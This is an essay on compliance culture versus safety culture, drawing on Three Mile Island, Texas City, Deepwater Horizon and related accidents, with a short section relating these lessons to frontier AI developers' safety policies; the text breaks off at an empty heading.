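# Compliance Culture and Safety Culture in Nuclear Power and Offshore Drilling, and What They Imply for Frontier AI Developers

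## Nuclear power, offshore drilling and the accidents that shaped their rules

People who study industrial accidents distinguish compliance culture from safety culture. In a compliance culture, managers and staff treat satisfying rules and auditors as the goal. In a safety culture, they share values and habits that lead them to act on hazards even when no rule or inspector requires it. Much of the evidence for this distinction comes from accidents in nuclear power and the oil industry.

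Nuclear power and offshore drilling are major-hazard industries, in which accidents are rare but a single one can kill many people or ruin a region. A reactor core holds a large amount of radioactive material, and its fuel keeps giving off heat after the reactor shuts down, so it still needs cooling. An offshore crew may drill through 10,000 feet of water into rock where the pressure exceeds 20,000 pounds per square inch, and oil and gas at that pressure will flow up the well unless something holds them back.

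Engineers protect reactors and deepwater wells with barriers, which are any equipment, procedures or people meant to stop a hazard from becoming an accident. In a reactor, the first barrier is the cladding, the thin metal tube around each fuel rod. A thick steel pressure vessel surrounds the core, and a gas-tight containment building surrounds the vessel. Emergency cooling pumps are barriers too, and so are the operators who decide whether to leave them running. On a deepwater well, the barriers include the cement that seals the hole and the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed that can cut the drill pipe and close the well. Large accidents are rare because several barriers usually have to fail together before anyone is hurt. For the same reason, a plant can run for a long time with one barrier missing without anyone noticing.

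A clean record is weak evidence of safety. If accidents of some kind happen at random, at an average rate of λ per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), the chance of seeing none in T reactor-years is e^(−λT). By early 1979, American utilities had run reactors for a little over 400 reactor-years. If the true rate was one serious accident in 400 reactor-years, the chance of getting that far without one was e^(−1), or about 37 percent. Four hundred reactor-years without an accident rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above roughly 3 in 400. At a rate just under that limit, the 72 reactors then operating would have had an accident about every two years.

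The arithmetic assumes that the risk stays constant, but years without accidents may raise it. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), usually called the Kemeny Commission, thought this had happened in nuclear power. It wrote that after many years with no visible harm to the public, the belief that the plants were safe enough had become a conviction. Yet a 1974 federal study had already estimated that a small leak from the cooling system was far more likely than the large pipe break that designers feared. The commission noted that, on the study's figures, the industry should have expected an accident like Three Mile Island within its first 400 reactor-years.

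### Three Mile Island

The accident took place at the second of two reactors on the site, near Middletown, Pennsylvania. Metropolitan Edison, a local utility, ran the reactor, and Babcock & Wilcox had supplied its nuclear section. According to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, the trouble began outside that section. At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that sent water to the steam generators stopped. The steam generators draw heat away from the reactor, so the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as they should have. Pressure rose in the primary system, the closed loop of water that cools the core, and a relief valve at the top of the loop opened to let steam out. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling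 water escaped through it as steam.

A light in the control room seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it indicated only that a signal to close had gone out. The plant had installed this light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. The operators also had no gauge for the water level in the pressure vessel, because the vessel was always full in normal operation. They relied on the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the loop, and took a high reading to mean that water covered the core. In a leak of this kind, the pressurizer level can rise while the loop is losing water.

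Emergency pumps had started automatically and were forcing about 1,000 gallons a minute into the system. The operators had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. More than 100 alarms went off in the first minutes, and the operators had no way to separate the important ones from the rest. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind. The leak went on for more than two hours. When the main coolant pumps began to vibrate, the operators switched them off too. The water then dropped below the top of the core, and the fuel overheated.

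The Kemeny Commission estimated that the cladding had failed on about 90 percent of the fuel rods. Its members could not yet tell how much of the fuel had melted, if any; the NRC now calls the event a partial meltdown. The outer barriers still contained nearly all the radioactive iodine. The primary loop alone retained about 7.5 million curies (a unit of radioactivity), and between 13 and 17 curies escaped. Between 2.4 and 13 million curies of inert radioactive gases also escaped, but they gave people nearby very small doses. The NRC estimates that the two million people around the plant received about 1 millirem each on average, compared with 6 from a chest X-ray. The Kemeny Commission quoted one projection of 0.7 extra cancer deaths in a population where about 325,000 people would die of cancer anyway, an increase too small to detect statistically.

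Officials disagreed for days about whether to evacuate. Governor Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. Some NRC officials wrongly believed that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor was about to explode. The reactor never ran again, and the commissioners judged the accident's worst health effect to be mental stress, which was severe but short-lived.

It is harder to say how close the accident came to catastrophe. The commission's staff calculated that the containment building and the bedrock beneath it would very probably have held in most of the radioactivity even if the core had melted through the reactor vessel. They added that such calculations were near the limit of engineering knowledge at the time.

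### What the Kemeny Commission concluded

Other investigators had blamed operator error for the accident at Three Mile Island. The Kemeny Commission agreed that it would have been a minor incident if the operators had not turned down the emergency cooling pumps, but it also asked why trained people had done so.

Operator training at Three Mile Island had met the NRC's standard, and the plant's candidates scored above the national average on the NRC's licensing examinations. But a candidate could fail the section on emergency procedures and still pass on the overall average. The operators' simulator also could not reproduce a rising pressurizer level with falling pressure, the combination they faced on the morning of the accident. The utility tended to treat a pass as proof of good training, so the commissioners thought the NRC's monitoring might be making matters worse.

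The utility's quality-assurance plan also met the NRC's requirements, which covered only equipment labeled "safety-related". The relief valve did not have this label because operators could shut the line with a second valve behind it, the block valve, and the block valve did not have it because the relief valve was in front. So the plan covered neither of the two valves that could have stopped the leak.

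The commissioners drew a general conclusion about the industry from cases like these: "The satisfaction of regulatory requirements is equated with safety." The regulations had grown so voluminous that utilities, suppliers and the NRC's own staff devoted immense effort and attention to establishing that everyone had complied. The commissioners did not want fewer safeguards, but they believed that such a mass of rules could itself harm safety.

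Earlier warnings had not reached operators. Relief valves had stuck open nine times before at plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors, and the company had not told its customers. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant made the same mistake with the emergency pumps, but it did no harm because their reactor was running at 9 percent of its power and they closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but it sent none. An NRC inspector raised the same issue in 1978 and made no progress for about five months. He went over his superiors' heads to two of the agency's commissioners and met them one week before the accident.

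Metropolitan Edison broke some of its own rules before the accident. Its procedures told operators to close the block valve whenever the pipe behind the relief valve grew hotter than 130°F. The pipe had been well above that for weeks, but the block valve was open. The utility also had too few inspectors to carry out its quality-assurance plan, and it had skipped the required two-yearly review of its procedures. According to Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*, the NRC proposed a fine of $155,000, the legal maximum. The NRC's inspectors concluded that the accident would not have happened if the operators had followed the procedure for a loss of coolant. The commissioners answered that the operators did not know they were losing coolant, and that the procedure was misleading in any case. Both sides have a point, since it seems clear to me that the staff followed some poor rules and broke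 some of the better ones.

The commissioners had studied one accident at one plant, and they extended their finding to the rest of the industry only "to the extent that the institutions we investigated are typical". They recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. Above all, they called for a change of attitude at the agency, which regulation cannot impose. Afterward, the NRC overhauled operator training and stationed at least two inspectors permanently at each plant, and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another.

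### Three accidents in the oil industry

Three later accidents shaped the rules for offshore drilling, as Three Mile Island had for nuclear power. *Lessons Learned* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) discusses the three accidents together.

- 1988, Piper Alpha. Gas leaked after faulty maintenance on a North Sea platform that Occidental Petroleum operated, and the explosions and fire killed 167 people. The British government then moved to a form of regulation based on safety results, as the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) recounts.
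- 2005, Texas City. An explosion at BP's refinery near Houston killed 15 people and injured more than 170. Federal investigators found that BP's managers had measured and rewarded the prevention of everyday injuries while the risk of a disaster grew.
- 2010, Deepwater Horizon. BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig of that name, killing 11 men and causing a vast oil spill. BP's safety record in the Gulf had until then been, by report, excellent.

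### Who regulates what

Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and created the NRC to separate the people who regulated reactors from the people who promoted them. The Kemeny Commission found that the NRC still had some of the old promotional attitude and had at times put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

The regulator of drilling in American federal waters had a similar built-in conflict. The Interior Department set up the Minerals Management Service in 1982 to manage offshore oil and gas and collect the revenue, and the agency also policed safety. After Deepwater Horizon, the department broke it up. One office took the revenue, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) took leasing and environmental review, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) took safety.

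On July 10, 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum merged the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement into the Marine Minerals Administration, leaving the revenue office separate. In its order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, the Department of the Interior argues that the root causes of Deepwater Horizon lay mainly in the companies' operations, not in how the old agency was organized, and that the safety rules written since 2010 remain in force. It also expects the merger to help advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities. Former investigators of the earlier regime have warned that the merger could weaken oversight (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The historical record better supports their view, since the National Commission found the old agency's permitting and oversight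 inadequate and called for an independent safety authority.

Onshore, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the US Department of Labor, regulates workplace safety, including at refineries such as Texas City. The US Chemical Safety Board investigates chemical accidents but cannot write rules or impose fines. In Britain, a single body, the Health and Safety Executive, covers both refineries and offshore platforms.

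### Frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People who write about AI governance compare these companies with nuclear power and offshore drilling because the harms they fear most from AI would also be rare and very large, so a few years without an accident prove little about a new model's safety. Developers also publish their own policies on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. An outsider reading such a policy faces the same difficulty as an NRC inspector reading the training records at Three Mile Island, because the documents may be in order while the people who rely on them are unprepared.

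## What compliance culture and safety culture mean, and how they come apart

A company in a dangerous industry has to comply with both the law and its own procedures. It complies with the law when it does what statutes, regulations and its license require, and a regulator can fine it or shut it down if it fails. It complies with its own procedures when its staff follow the instructions it wrote for them. The two overlap because regulators often require written procedures, but the company usually decides what goes into them. For example, Metropolitan Edison's staff ignored the utility's own instruction to close the block valve above 130°F.

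Compliance culture can develop around either set. People ask whether an inspector would accept a piece of work, and if so, they ask nothing more about it. People with this habit can have an excellent record or a poor one, because someone who cares mainly about passing inspections may care less when no inspection is due. In a draft report six years after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2016) said that a "culture of minimal regulatory compliance" persisted in the Gulf of Mexico.

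Paper compliance means having documents that satisfy a requirement but do not provide the protection the requirement was for. An emergency plan can be complete and signed, with nothing in it forged, and still be useless because half its telephone numbers are out of date.

### Where the term "safety culture" comes from

The term "safety culture" dates from 1986, when the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), an expert panel, reviewed the Chernobyl explosion for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body. The panel concluded that formal procedures were not enough without a "nuclear safety culture". American investigators had come close to the same idea six years earlier, when they blamed management more than hardware for the weaknesses in reactor safety in the NRC's own inquiry into Three Mile Island.

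The panel used the term again in 1988 but did not define it precisely until the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). There it defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and in individuals, that ensure safety questions at a nuclear plant come before everything else and get "the attention warranted by their significance". Safety culture has two parts, the framework managers set up and the response of the staff working within it. The panel wanted staff to approach tasks with a questioning attitude, asking what could go wrong and what they would do if it did. It also wanted them to work carefully and tell one another what they found.

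The panel expected every reader to reply, "But this is what we do already", so it added signs to look for and questions to ask. One question was whether staff follow procedures strictly even when quicker methods are available. So safety culture, as its inventors understood it, includes following the rules. They objected to people applying good practices "mechanically".

*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the National Commission's report on Deepwater Horizon, gives a later definition from Britain's Health and Safety Executive. That definition describes safety culture as the product of values, attitudes, skills and patterns of behavior that determine how committed an organization is to managing health and safety, and how well it does so. In this sense every organization has a safety culture, good or bad, whereas a company that neglects its hazards has none under the IAEA's definition.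 Investigators who write that a company had a "poor safety culture" are using the British definition, usually without noticing. The British definition also covers workplace health and safety in general, while the IAEA's originally covered only nuclear plants.

The NRC took up safety culture slowly. In 1989 it told plant managers that they had a duty to foster one. According to the NRC's *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors*, the agency then tightened its inspections after 2002, when the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was found to be badly degraded. A 2011 policy statement defined safety culture as the values and behaviors that result when leaders and staff together put safety ahead of competing goals. Unlike the IAEA's definition, this one makes explicit that safety competes with other goals, such as production and cost.

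The 2011 statement encourages plant owners to have a good safety culture but does not require it. Lochbaum (2014) mocked the agency for this in *NRC and Safety Culture*, a post on the blog of the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists. He describes the statement correctly, but it is hard to see how an inspector would enforce a rule that required an attitude, and the easiest way for a plant owner to meet such a rule would be through paperwork.

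In 2012 INPO, the utilities' own inspection body, published a list of ten traits of a healthy nuclear safety culture, in three groups. Some are traits of individuals, such as personal accountability and a questioning attitude. Others concern managers, including how they make decisions and whether they treat staff with respect. The rest concern systems, including whether the plant finds and fixes its problems and whether people can raise concerns. Inspectors can look for these traits more easily than they can apply a definition, but managers can also treat a list like this as a form to fill in.

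### Four relations between a rule and a failure

Some accidents happen because a company breaks a rule that would have prevented them. In November 2003 a gas line ruptured on Forties Alpha, a BP platform in the North Sea, and flooded it with methane. The day was windy and nothing produced a spark, so the gas did not ignite. BP admitted that it had broken the law by letting the pipes corrode, and paid a $290,000 fine.

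Sometimes no rule covers a hazard. In 2002 BP considered getting rid of some 1950s equipment at its Texas City refinery that had already caused serious releases. It kept the equipment, partly because of cost and partly because an exemption in the federal air rules allowed it to. The NRC's quality-assurance requirements also left out both of the valves that could have stopped the leak at Three Mile Island.

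A company may also meet a rule only on paper. Before Three Mile Island, a candidate could get an NRC operator license after failing the exam section on emergencies, so a valid license did not show that an operator could handle an emergency.

Finally, a company may follow a rule in substance and still have an accident. Halliburton, the contractor that later cemented BP's Macondo well, also cemented the Montara well in the Timor Sea off Australia. The cement failed in August 2009, and the well leaked tens of thousands of barrels of oil over two and a half months. The Australian inquiry declined to criticize Halliburton, because the well's operator controlled the cementing and expected the contractor only to follow instructions. Similarly, the operators at Three Mile Island were following their training when they cut back the emergency pumps.

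Real accidents are not always easy to classify. Eight months after its disaster at Bhopal in India, Union Carbide had an accident at its chemical plant in Institute, West Virginia. Silbey (2009), in *Taming Prometheus*, recounts that federal workplace inspectors had earlier declared the Institute plant in good working order. After the accident, they found hundreds of longstanding violations and called it "an accident waiting to happen". So the company had been breaking rules while its record indicated that it was following them.

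The right remedy depends on how compliance and safety are related in a given case. Enforcement works on a company that breaks rules. If a company complies only on paper, inspectors have to watch the work as well as read the file. Regulators can fill a gap with a new rule, though usually only after the gap has caused harm. When people followed the rule and it was not enough, adding another may make things worse, as the Kemeny Commission feared. The case for safety culture is strongest where no rule applies or where following the rule is not enough.

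### Two plants with the same record

Suppose two reactors of the same design have identical inspection records, with no violations in five years. Each has a valve that must close within ten seconds, and the rules require staff to test it every month. In the last four tests, the valve at each plant took six, seven, eight and then nine seconds to close. Both valves passed every time, and no rule covers the trend.

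The technician at the first plant records a pass and goes on to the next job. The technician at the second plant also records a pass, but tells a supervisor that the valve is slowing. The supervisor orders an expensive one-day reactor shutdown so the valve can be opened up. An inspector who reads both logs the following week will see the same four figures. If the valve sticks at the first plant two months later, that will be the first outward sign of a difference between the plants.

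The other relations appear if the details change. If a rule had required staff to report any slowing, the first plant would have broken it. If its technician had copied out last month's figure without running the test, the plant would have met the rule only on paper. If both plants had replaced the valve on schedule with another of the same bad design, both would have met the rule in substance and might still have had the accident. A good culture would have helped in that case only if somebody had asked why the old valve wore out.

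The important difference between the two plants is how the company treats people who stop the reactor over a fault that turns out to be harmless. The technician at the second plant need not be a better person than the one at the first. Such stops will happen often, because most slow valves would probably not have stuck. The IAEA's panel advised companies not to base rewards on output alone and not to punish errors in a way that encourages people to hide them.

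The identical records are the least realistic part of the story. Staff who ignore a trend that no rule covers will probably also miss some things that rules do cover, so the records should diverge over the years. There is some evidence from American reactors on how far they diverge.

### Why organizations drift toward paper

Sociologists have described several ways an organization can keep its paperwork in order while losing control of its hazards. Robert Merton described one in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). An organization needs predictable behavior, so it trains its officials to follow rules and rewards them when they do. The officials grow attached to the rules, forget what they were for, and apply them even in unusual cases where they don't serve that purpose. Merton called this the displacement of goals. One of his examples was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot of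 Admiral Byrd's expedition to Antarctica. American officials refused Balchen citizenship because he had not lived in the United States for five continuous years, even though he had missed part of that time because he was in Antarctica with an American expedition, on a ship that flew the American flag.

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt many of their departments, plans and procedures because outsiders expect them to. This formal structure brings approval and money, but it often gets in the way of the work. So managers maintain it for outsiders, let staff do the job in their own way, and avoid checking too closely whether the work matches the formal structure. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. Schools, for example, check teachers' credentials carefully but seldom look at what happens in the classroom.

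Merton's officials take the rule too seriously, which leads people to follow it where it does not fit, as at Three Mile Island. Meyer and Rowan's managers hardly take it seriously, which leads to paper compliance. An outsider can sometimes spot this decoupling by following the advice of the organizational culture theorist Edgar Schein, quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*. Schein suggests looking for places where what people do conflicts with the values that management professes, and then finding out what drives the behavior.

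Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) concerns the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. Rubber rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to reach them. After a flight in 1981, engineers found a damaged ring. They analyzed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and wrote up the decision. Later shuttles also returned safely with damaged rings. Each safe return made the damage seem more normal, so engineers came to accept more of it. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

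A presidential commission had suggested that NASA managers had evaded the agency's rules. Vaughan concluded that the managers had mostly followed the rules, and that the agency had changed its own standard one documented decision at a time. Something similar may have happened at Three Mile Island with the overheated pipe behind the relief valve.

### Objections to the idea

Investigators usually diagnose a bad safety culture after an accident, when they are looking for shortcuts, fear and neglect. These diagnoses deserve some suspicion, because investigators seldom look as hard at similar plants that had no accident and so cannot say whether the same problems are just as common there.

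Susan Silbey, a sociologist at MIT, makes the more political argument that talk about safety culture shifts responsibility onto individuals, often the workers with the least authority. She says it also ignores the conflicting interests and very unequal power of people within a company. She searched newspapers, magazines and academic journals and found more than 2,250 articles that mentioned safety culture between 2000 and 2007, against 570 in the decade before. She connects the rise to a period in which governments were cutting back regulation and other ways of sharing risk.

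One of Silbey's examples does not support her argument well. She criticizes the judge who investigated the 1988 Clapham Junction rail crash in London, which killed 35 people, for directing his recommendations at laborers. But he called for better recruitment and training and an end to excessive overtime, which managers control. The IAEA's panel also put the duty on senior management first and on staff second. Her criticism of research practice is stronger, since most studies do measure culture by asking individual employees about their attitudes.

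Safety culture is also hard to measure. Edwards, Davey and Armstrong report in a review of the research that there is still little agreement on what safety culture is or what it consists of. Applying the IAEA's definition also requires someone to judge how significant a hazard is before assessing whether it got the attention it deserved. An earlier review for the NRC found that evidence linking culture to safe operation was easier to find for chemical plants than for nuclear ones, and that reliable indicators were still lacking.

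### What a survey of American reactors found

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) analyzes INPO's summer 2010 survey of US nuclear workers. Two of the researchers worked for the NRC and one for INPO, which owned the data. The survey went to 6,333 randomly chosen workers at nearly every nuclear plant in the country. Just under half responded, and 2,876 gave usable answers, an average of 46 at each of 63 sites. They rated statements such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers kept 60 of the original 110 statements and averaged the answers for each site.

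They then compared each site's average with eleven measures of its performance, in 2010 and again in 2011. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and −1 means a perfect relation in which higher survey scores go with fewer problems.

| Measure of trouble | Correlation, 2010 | Correlation, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns of the reactor | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Inspection findings that inspectors traced to a cross-cutting weakness | −0.39 | −0.20 (not significant) |
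| Concerns that site staff took to the NRC | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Injury accidents among staff | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.25 (not significant) |

Of the 22 correlations with the overall score, 13 were statistically significant. If culture and performance were unrelated, about one would be significant by chance, though the 22 tests are not independent because the measures overlap. The significant correlations ran from −0.26 to −0.45. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so culture scores accounted for roughly 7 to 20 percent of the differences between sites. The estimates are also imprecise because there were only 63 sites. The true correlation with emergency shutdowns in 2010 could reasonably be anywhere from about −0.13 to −0.57.

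These figures are modest and do not show that culture causes performance, as Morrow and colleagues point out. Staff may well rate a plant lower because it keeps shutting down unexpectedly, and some of the 2010 shutdowns came before the survey. The correlations with 2011 results are slightly stronger evidence, but plants with problems one year tend to have them the next. Some of the performance measures are also not independent of culture, because NRC inspectors judge a plant's habits when they trace a finding to a cross-cutting weakness. Miller, Hammond and colleagues (2019) cite the study as evidence that "as safety culture improves, so does safety performance", which a single survey cannot show.

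Even so, the study partly answers the complaint about hindsight, because the researchers surveyed plants that had not had a disaster and found that the scores gave some indication of later trouble. The evidence from offshore drilling is thinner. Morrow and colleagues mention an earlier study of 13 oil and gas installations in which the correlations were in the expected direction, but none was statistically significant.

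Nearly all respondents agreed strongly with statements about their own responsibility for safety, and those answers had little relation to plant performance. People seem to judge their colleagues and managers more accurately than themselves. The overall survey score had no significant relation to staff injuries in either year. Companies such as BP relied on injury rates as a sign that they were safe, but the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council observe that large accidents mostly have causes unrelated to those that injury-prevention programs target.

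### The Deepwater Horizon survey

Reviewers from Lloyd's Register, a British inspection company, visited the Deepwater Horizon from March 12 to 16, 2010, about five weeks before the blowout. Transocean, which owned the rig and employed most of its crew, had commissioned the review to understand its own safety culture, according to a Lloyd's Register statement published by Energy Voice. The reviewers surveyed and interviewed hundreds of employees onshore and on four rigs. They interviewed at least 40 people on the Deepwater Horizon, according to a summary of a New York Times report by the law firm Parker Waichman LLP.

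The reviewers found the rig "relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management". In their survey, 46 percent of crew members felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, and 15 percent thought there were not always enough people to do the work safely. Some Transocean crews complained that the safety manual was hard to navigate and did not distinguish clearly between what they had to do and how to do it. According to SEJ's *Workers on Doomed Rig Voiced Concern About Safety* (2010), workers also told the reviewers that drilling took priority over planned maintenance. The reviewers warned that Transocean's front-line crews "don't always know what they don't know". A year after the blowout, the Coast Guard concluded that Transocean had a poor safety culture.

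I think the survey's detailed findings were useful but its overall verdict was not. It found fear, understaffing and unrecognized hazards while there was still time to do something about them. But it also gave a rig that was about to explode an overall rating of "relatively strong", which was no use to Transocean. The 46 percent figure is hard to interpret without the figures for the other three rigs, which did not blow out. The question was also about other people's fear, so the result does not mean that nearly half the crew were afraid themselves.

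Government Executive's *Fear Kills* (2010) quotes the reviewers as saying that almost everyone felt able to raise safety concerns, and expected action on them, if the matter was within the rig's immediate control. The crew therefore seem to have trusted one another and their supervisors on board more than anyone further up. British inspectors had found a similar mixture on four of Transocean's North Sea rigs the year before. SHP, a British health and safety magazine, reports that they praised the company's training and communication but also described a culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance". These findings support Silbey's objection that a company does not have one culture that everyone shares. An average score for a rig can hide the point at which people stop speaking up.

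The survey also covered only Transocean's people. Halliburton's cement for the Macondo well had repeatedly failed its own laboratory tests, and Halliburton's onshore managers let the job go ahead, apparently without making sure the cement was stable. No survey of the drilling crew would have picked this up, because the people with the test results worked for another company.

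## Personal safety and process safety: BP at Grangemouth, Texas City and Prudhoe Bay

Personal safety, also called occupational safety, means preventing injuries to individual workers, such as falls and cuts, with measures like handrails and hard hats. Process safety means preventing leaks, explosions and other large releases through the design, maintenance and control of the plant, including correctly sized relief valves and accurate level gauges. Around 2000, BP became good at reducing injuries and took this as a sign that its plants were safe.

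Injuries are common enough to count. American companies report to OSHA their yearly number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers. In 2004 the rate for refineries was 1.5, according to the oil-industry journalist Izundu. At that rate, BP's Texas City refinery, with about 1,800 employees, would have recorded 27 cases a year. If its managers had halved the rate, they would have seen the difference within a year or two.

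Explosions, like reactor accidents, are too rare to count in this way. If a refinery's true rate is one major explosion in 30 years, the chance of five years without one is e^(−5/30), or about 85 percent. If neglect tripled the rate to one in ten years, the chance would still be e^(−5/10), or about 61 percent. The refinery would probably go five years without an explosion in either case. A falling injury rate doesn't help managers tell the two cases apart, because the measures that prevent falls and cuts don't stop a pipe from corroding.

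At Texas City, personal safety and process safety moved in opposite directions, although the two might improve together if careful managers attended to both. The refinery reported its best-ever injury rate in July 2004, but its losses of containment (escapes of oil, gas or other material from the equipment meant to hold it) rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. These escapes were frequent enough to show a trend, so BP had a usable measure of process safety, which it tracked but did not use to manage the refinery.

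### Grangemouth

Between May 29 and June 10, 2000, BP's complex at Grangemouth in Scotland had three accidents. A power failure forced an emergency shutdown of the refinery, a main steam pipe burst, and a fire broke out in a unit that makes gasoline. Britain's Health and Safety Executive traced all three to weaknesses in safety management that had existed for some time. *Lessons Learned* quotes the agency's conclusion that BP had not achieved the control and maintenance "required by law", so Grangemouth was at least partly a failure to comply with existing rules.

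BP's chief executive told staff that October that the company would learn from these accidents. In a 2004 article on the lessons, three of its senior process safety engineers wrote that the company had paid too much attention to short-term costs, and that safety was "unofficially sacrificed to cost reductions". Staff had skipped some inspections that regulators required, and under cost pressure they eventually stopped asking the right questions. The engineers advised other companies to track indicators of major hazards, because the number of days lost to injury was a poor guide to them.

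One of the three engineers was the process safety manager at Texas City. But the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) later found that many BP managers, including top executives, knew little about the lessons of Grangemouth.

### The explosion at Texas City

The CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) reconstructs the accident almost minute by minute. It happened in a unit that raised the octane of gasoline ingredients, while operators were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after a month of maintenance. In normal operation the liquid at the bottom of the tower was about six and a half feet deep.

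Managers knew before the restart that the tower's level gauge, a pressure valve and the sight glass that let workers check the level by eye were all faulty. On March 22, 2005, a supervisor told technicians to stop checking the critical alarms because there was no time to finish. Supervisors signed off on equipment checks that no one had done.

The night crew began filling the tower at 2:15 the next morning. One alarm sounded at 7.6 feet, but a second, set slightly higher, failed. The crew stopped when the gauge read 99 percent, which should have meant about 9 feet, but the liquid was already 13 feet deep.

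The day crew resumed filling just before 10 a.m. with the outlet valve closed. The startup procedure required them to send liquid to storage through this valve, but the operator believed he had been told not to, and the storage tanks were nearly full. The instruction had come by telephone and was not in the log. The operator was running three units at once, and the unit's crews had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. His supervisor left for a family emergency at 10:47, and nobody replaced him.

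By 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the gauge read 7.9 feet and falling. The gauge covered only the bottom 9 feet of the tower and was calibrated from a data sheet that nobody had updated since about 1975. The control screen did not show the flows in and out side by side, so the operator had no easy way to see that the tower was filling.

Ten minutes later, liquid spilled over the top into a pipe that ran down the outside of the tower. The weight of the liquid raised the pressure at the foot of the pipe from about 21 to 64 pounds per square inch, and three relief valves opened there, as they should have. The valves released the liquid into a blowdown drum, a vessel meant to catch such releases. The drum had a 1950s design and vented through a tall stack into the open air. A safer system would have sent the vapor to a flare to be burned. The drum overflowed, and about 7,600 gallons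 of flammable liquid, nearly a full tanker truck, came out of the stack in less than two minutes.

The engine of a pickup truck idling about 25 feet from the drum probably ignited the vapor at 1:20 p.m. The 15 people who died were contractors in or near work trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the drum. Most of the dead and injured did not need to be there during the restart. BP's policy required managers to clear the area first, but nobody had carried out any of the policy's steps.

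BP's investigators concluded that the failure of staff to follow procedures was a critical factor, according to EHS Today's *BP* (2005). The CSB agreed that the operators made errors but found that abnormally high liquid levels had occurred in almost every startup of the unit since 2000. Operators kept the level high on purpose because a loss of flow could damage a furnace connected to the tower. BP had not investigated these startups or corrected the procedure. This is an example of what Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance, except that at Texas City nobody wrote down a decision to accept the risk.

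### Budget cuts and warnings

BP had acquired the refinery when it merged with Amoco, and much of the neglect dated from Amoco's ownership. Capital spending at Texas City fell by 84 percent between 1992 and 2000. In 1999 BP's chief executive ordered business units to cut their cash costs by at least 25 percent from 1998 levels. The head of one BP refinery thought the cut was unsafe after years of earlier cuts, and refused to make all of it. Texas City cut its fixed costs by 23 percent in one year. Its central training staff eventually shrank from 28 people to eight, and it cut the number of control-room operators for the area that included the unit from two to one.

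In late 2004 executives asked for another 25 percent cut in the 2005 budget. The head of the Texas City refinery objected and won back less than half of the money. This second cut had been in force for less than three months when the tower exploded, so it can hardly have caused the faults in the gauge and alarms. The cuts of the 1990s had much more time to do damage. BP raised maintenance spending at the refinery by a third in 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns.

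BP's managers received many warnings about the refinery. In 2002 its new director found the equipment "in complete decline", and an internal analysis that year traced the problem to a decade of reduced maintenance. In 2004 three accidents there killed three workers. A consultant surveyed 1,080 employees late that year and found that they had an exceptional fear of catastrophe, while workers thought their managers "too worried about seat belts". The site's business plan of March 15, 2005, warned that the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months. Two days later the refinery's head told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

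The company responded to such warnings mostly by trying to make workers follow rules. In 2004 managers introduced a "Compliance Delivery" program and a disciplinary policy for deliberate violations. They also told a visiting executive that the refinery would rely on people and procedures rather than new equipment wherever possible, and acknowledged that this left a "shrinking margin for human error". After the explosion, BP blamed its staff for failing to follow procedures. A CSB investigator called procedures the least reliable safeguard against accidents of this kind.

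The bonus plan also gave cost measures a weight of 50 percent and safety only 10 percent. In 2003–2004 the only safety measure was OSHA's injury rate, which leaves out deaths. Until 2003 the formula had also included how many process safety repairs and other follow-up actions the refinery had closed. The process safety manager said that the closure rate dropped after BP removed this measure, from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004. One refinery's figures over two years cannot prove that the bonus mattered, but it plausibly did.

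### The Chemical Safety Board and the Baker Panel

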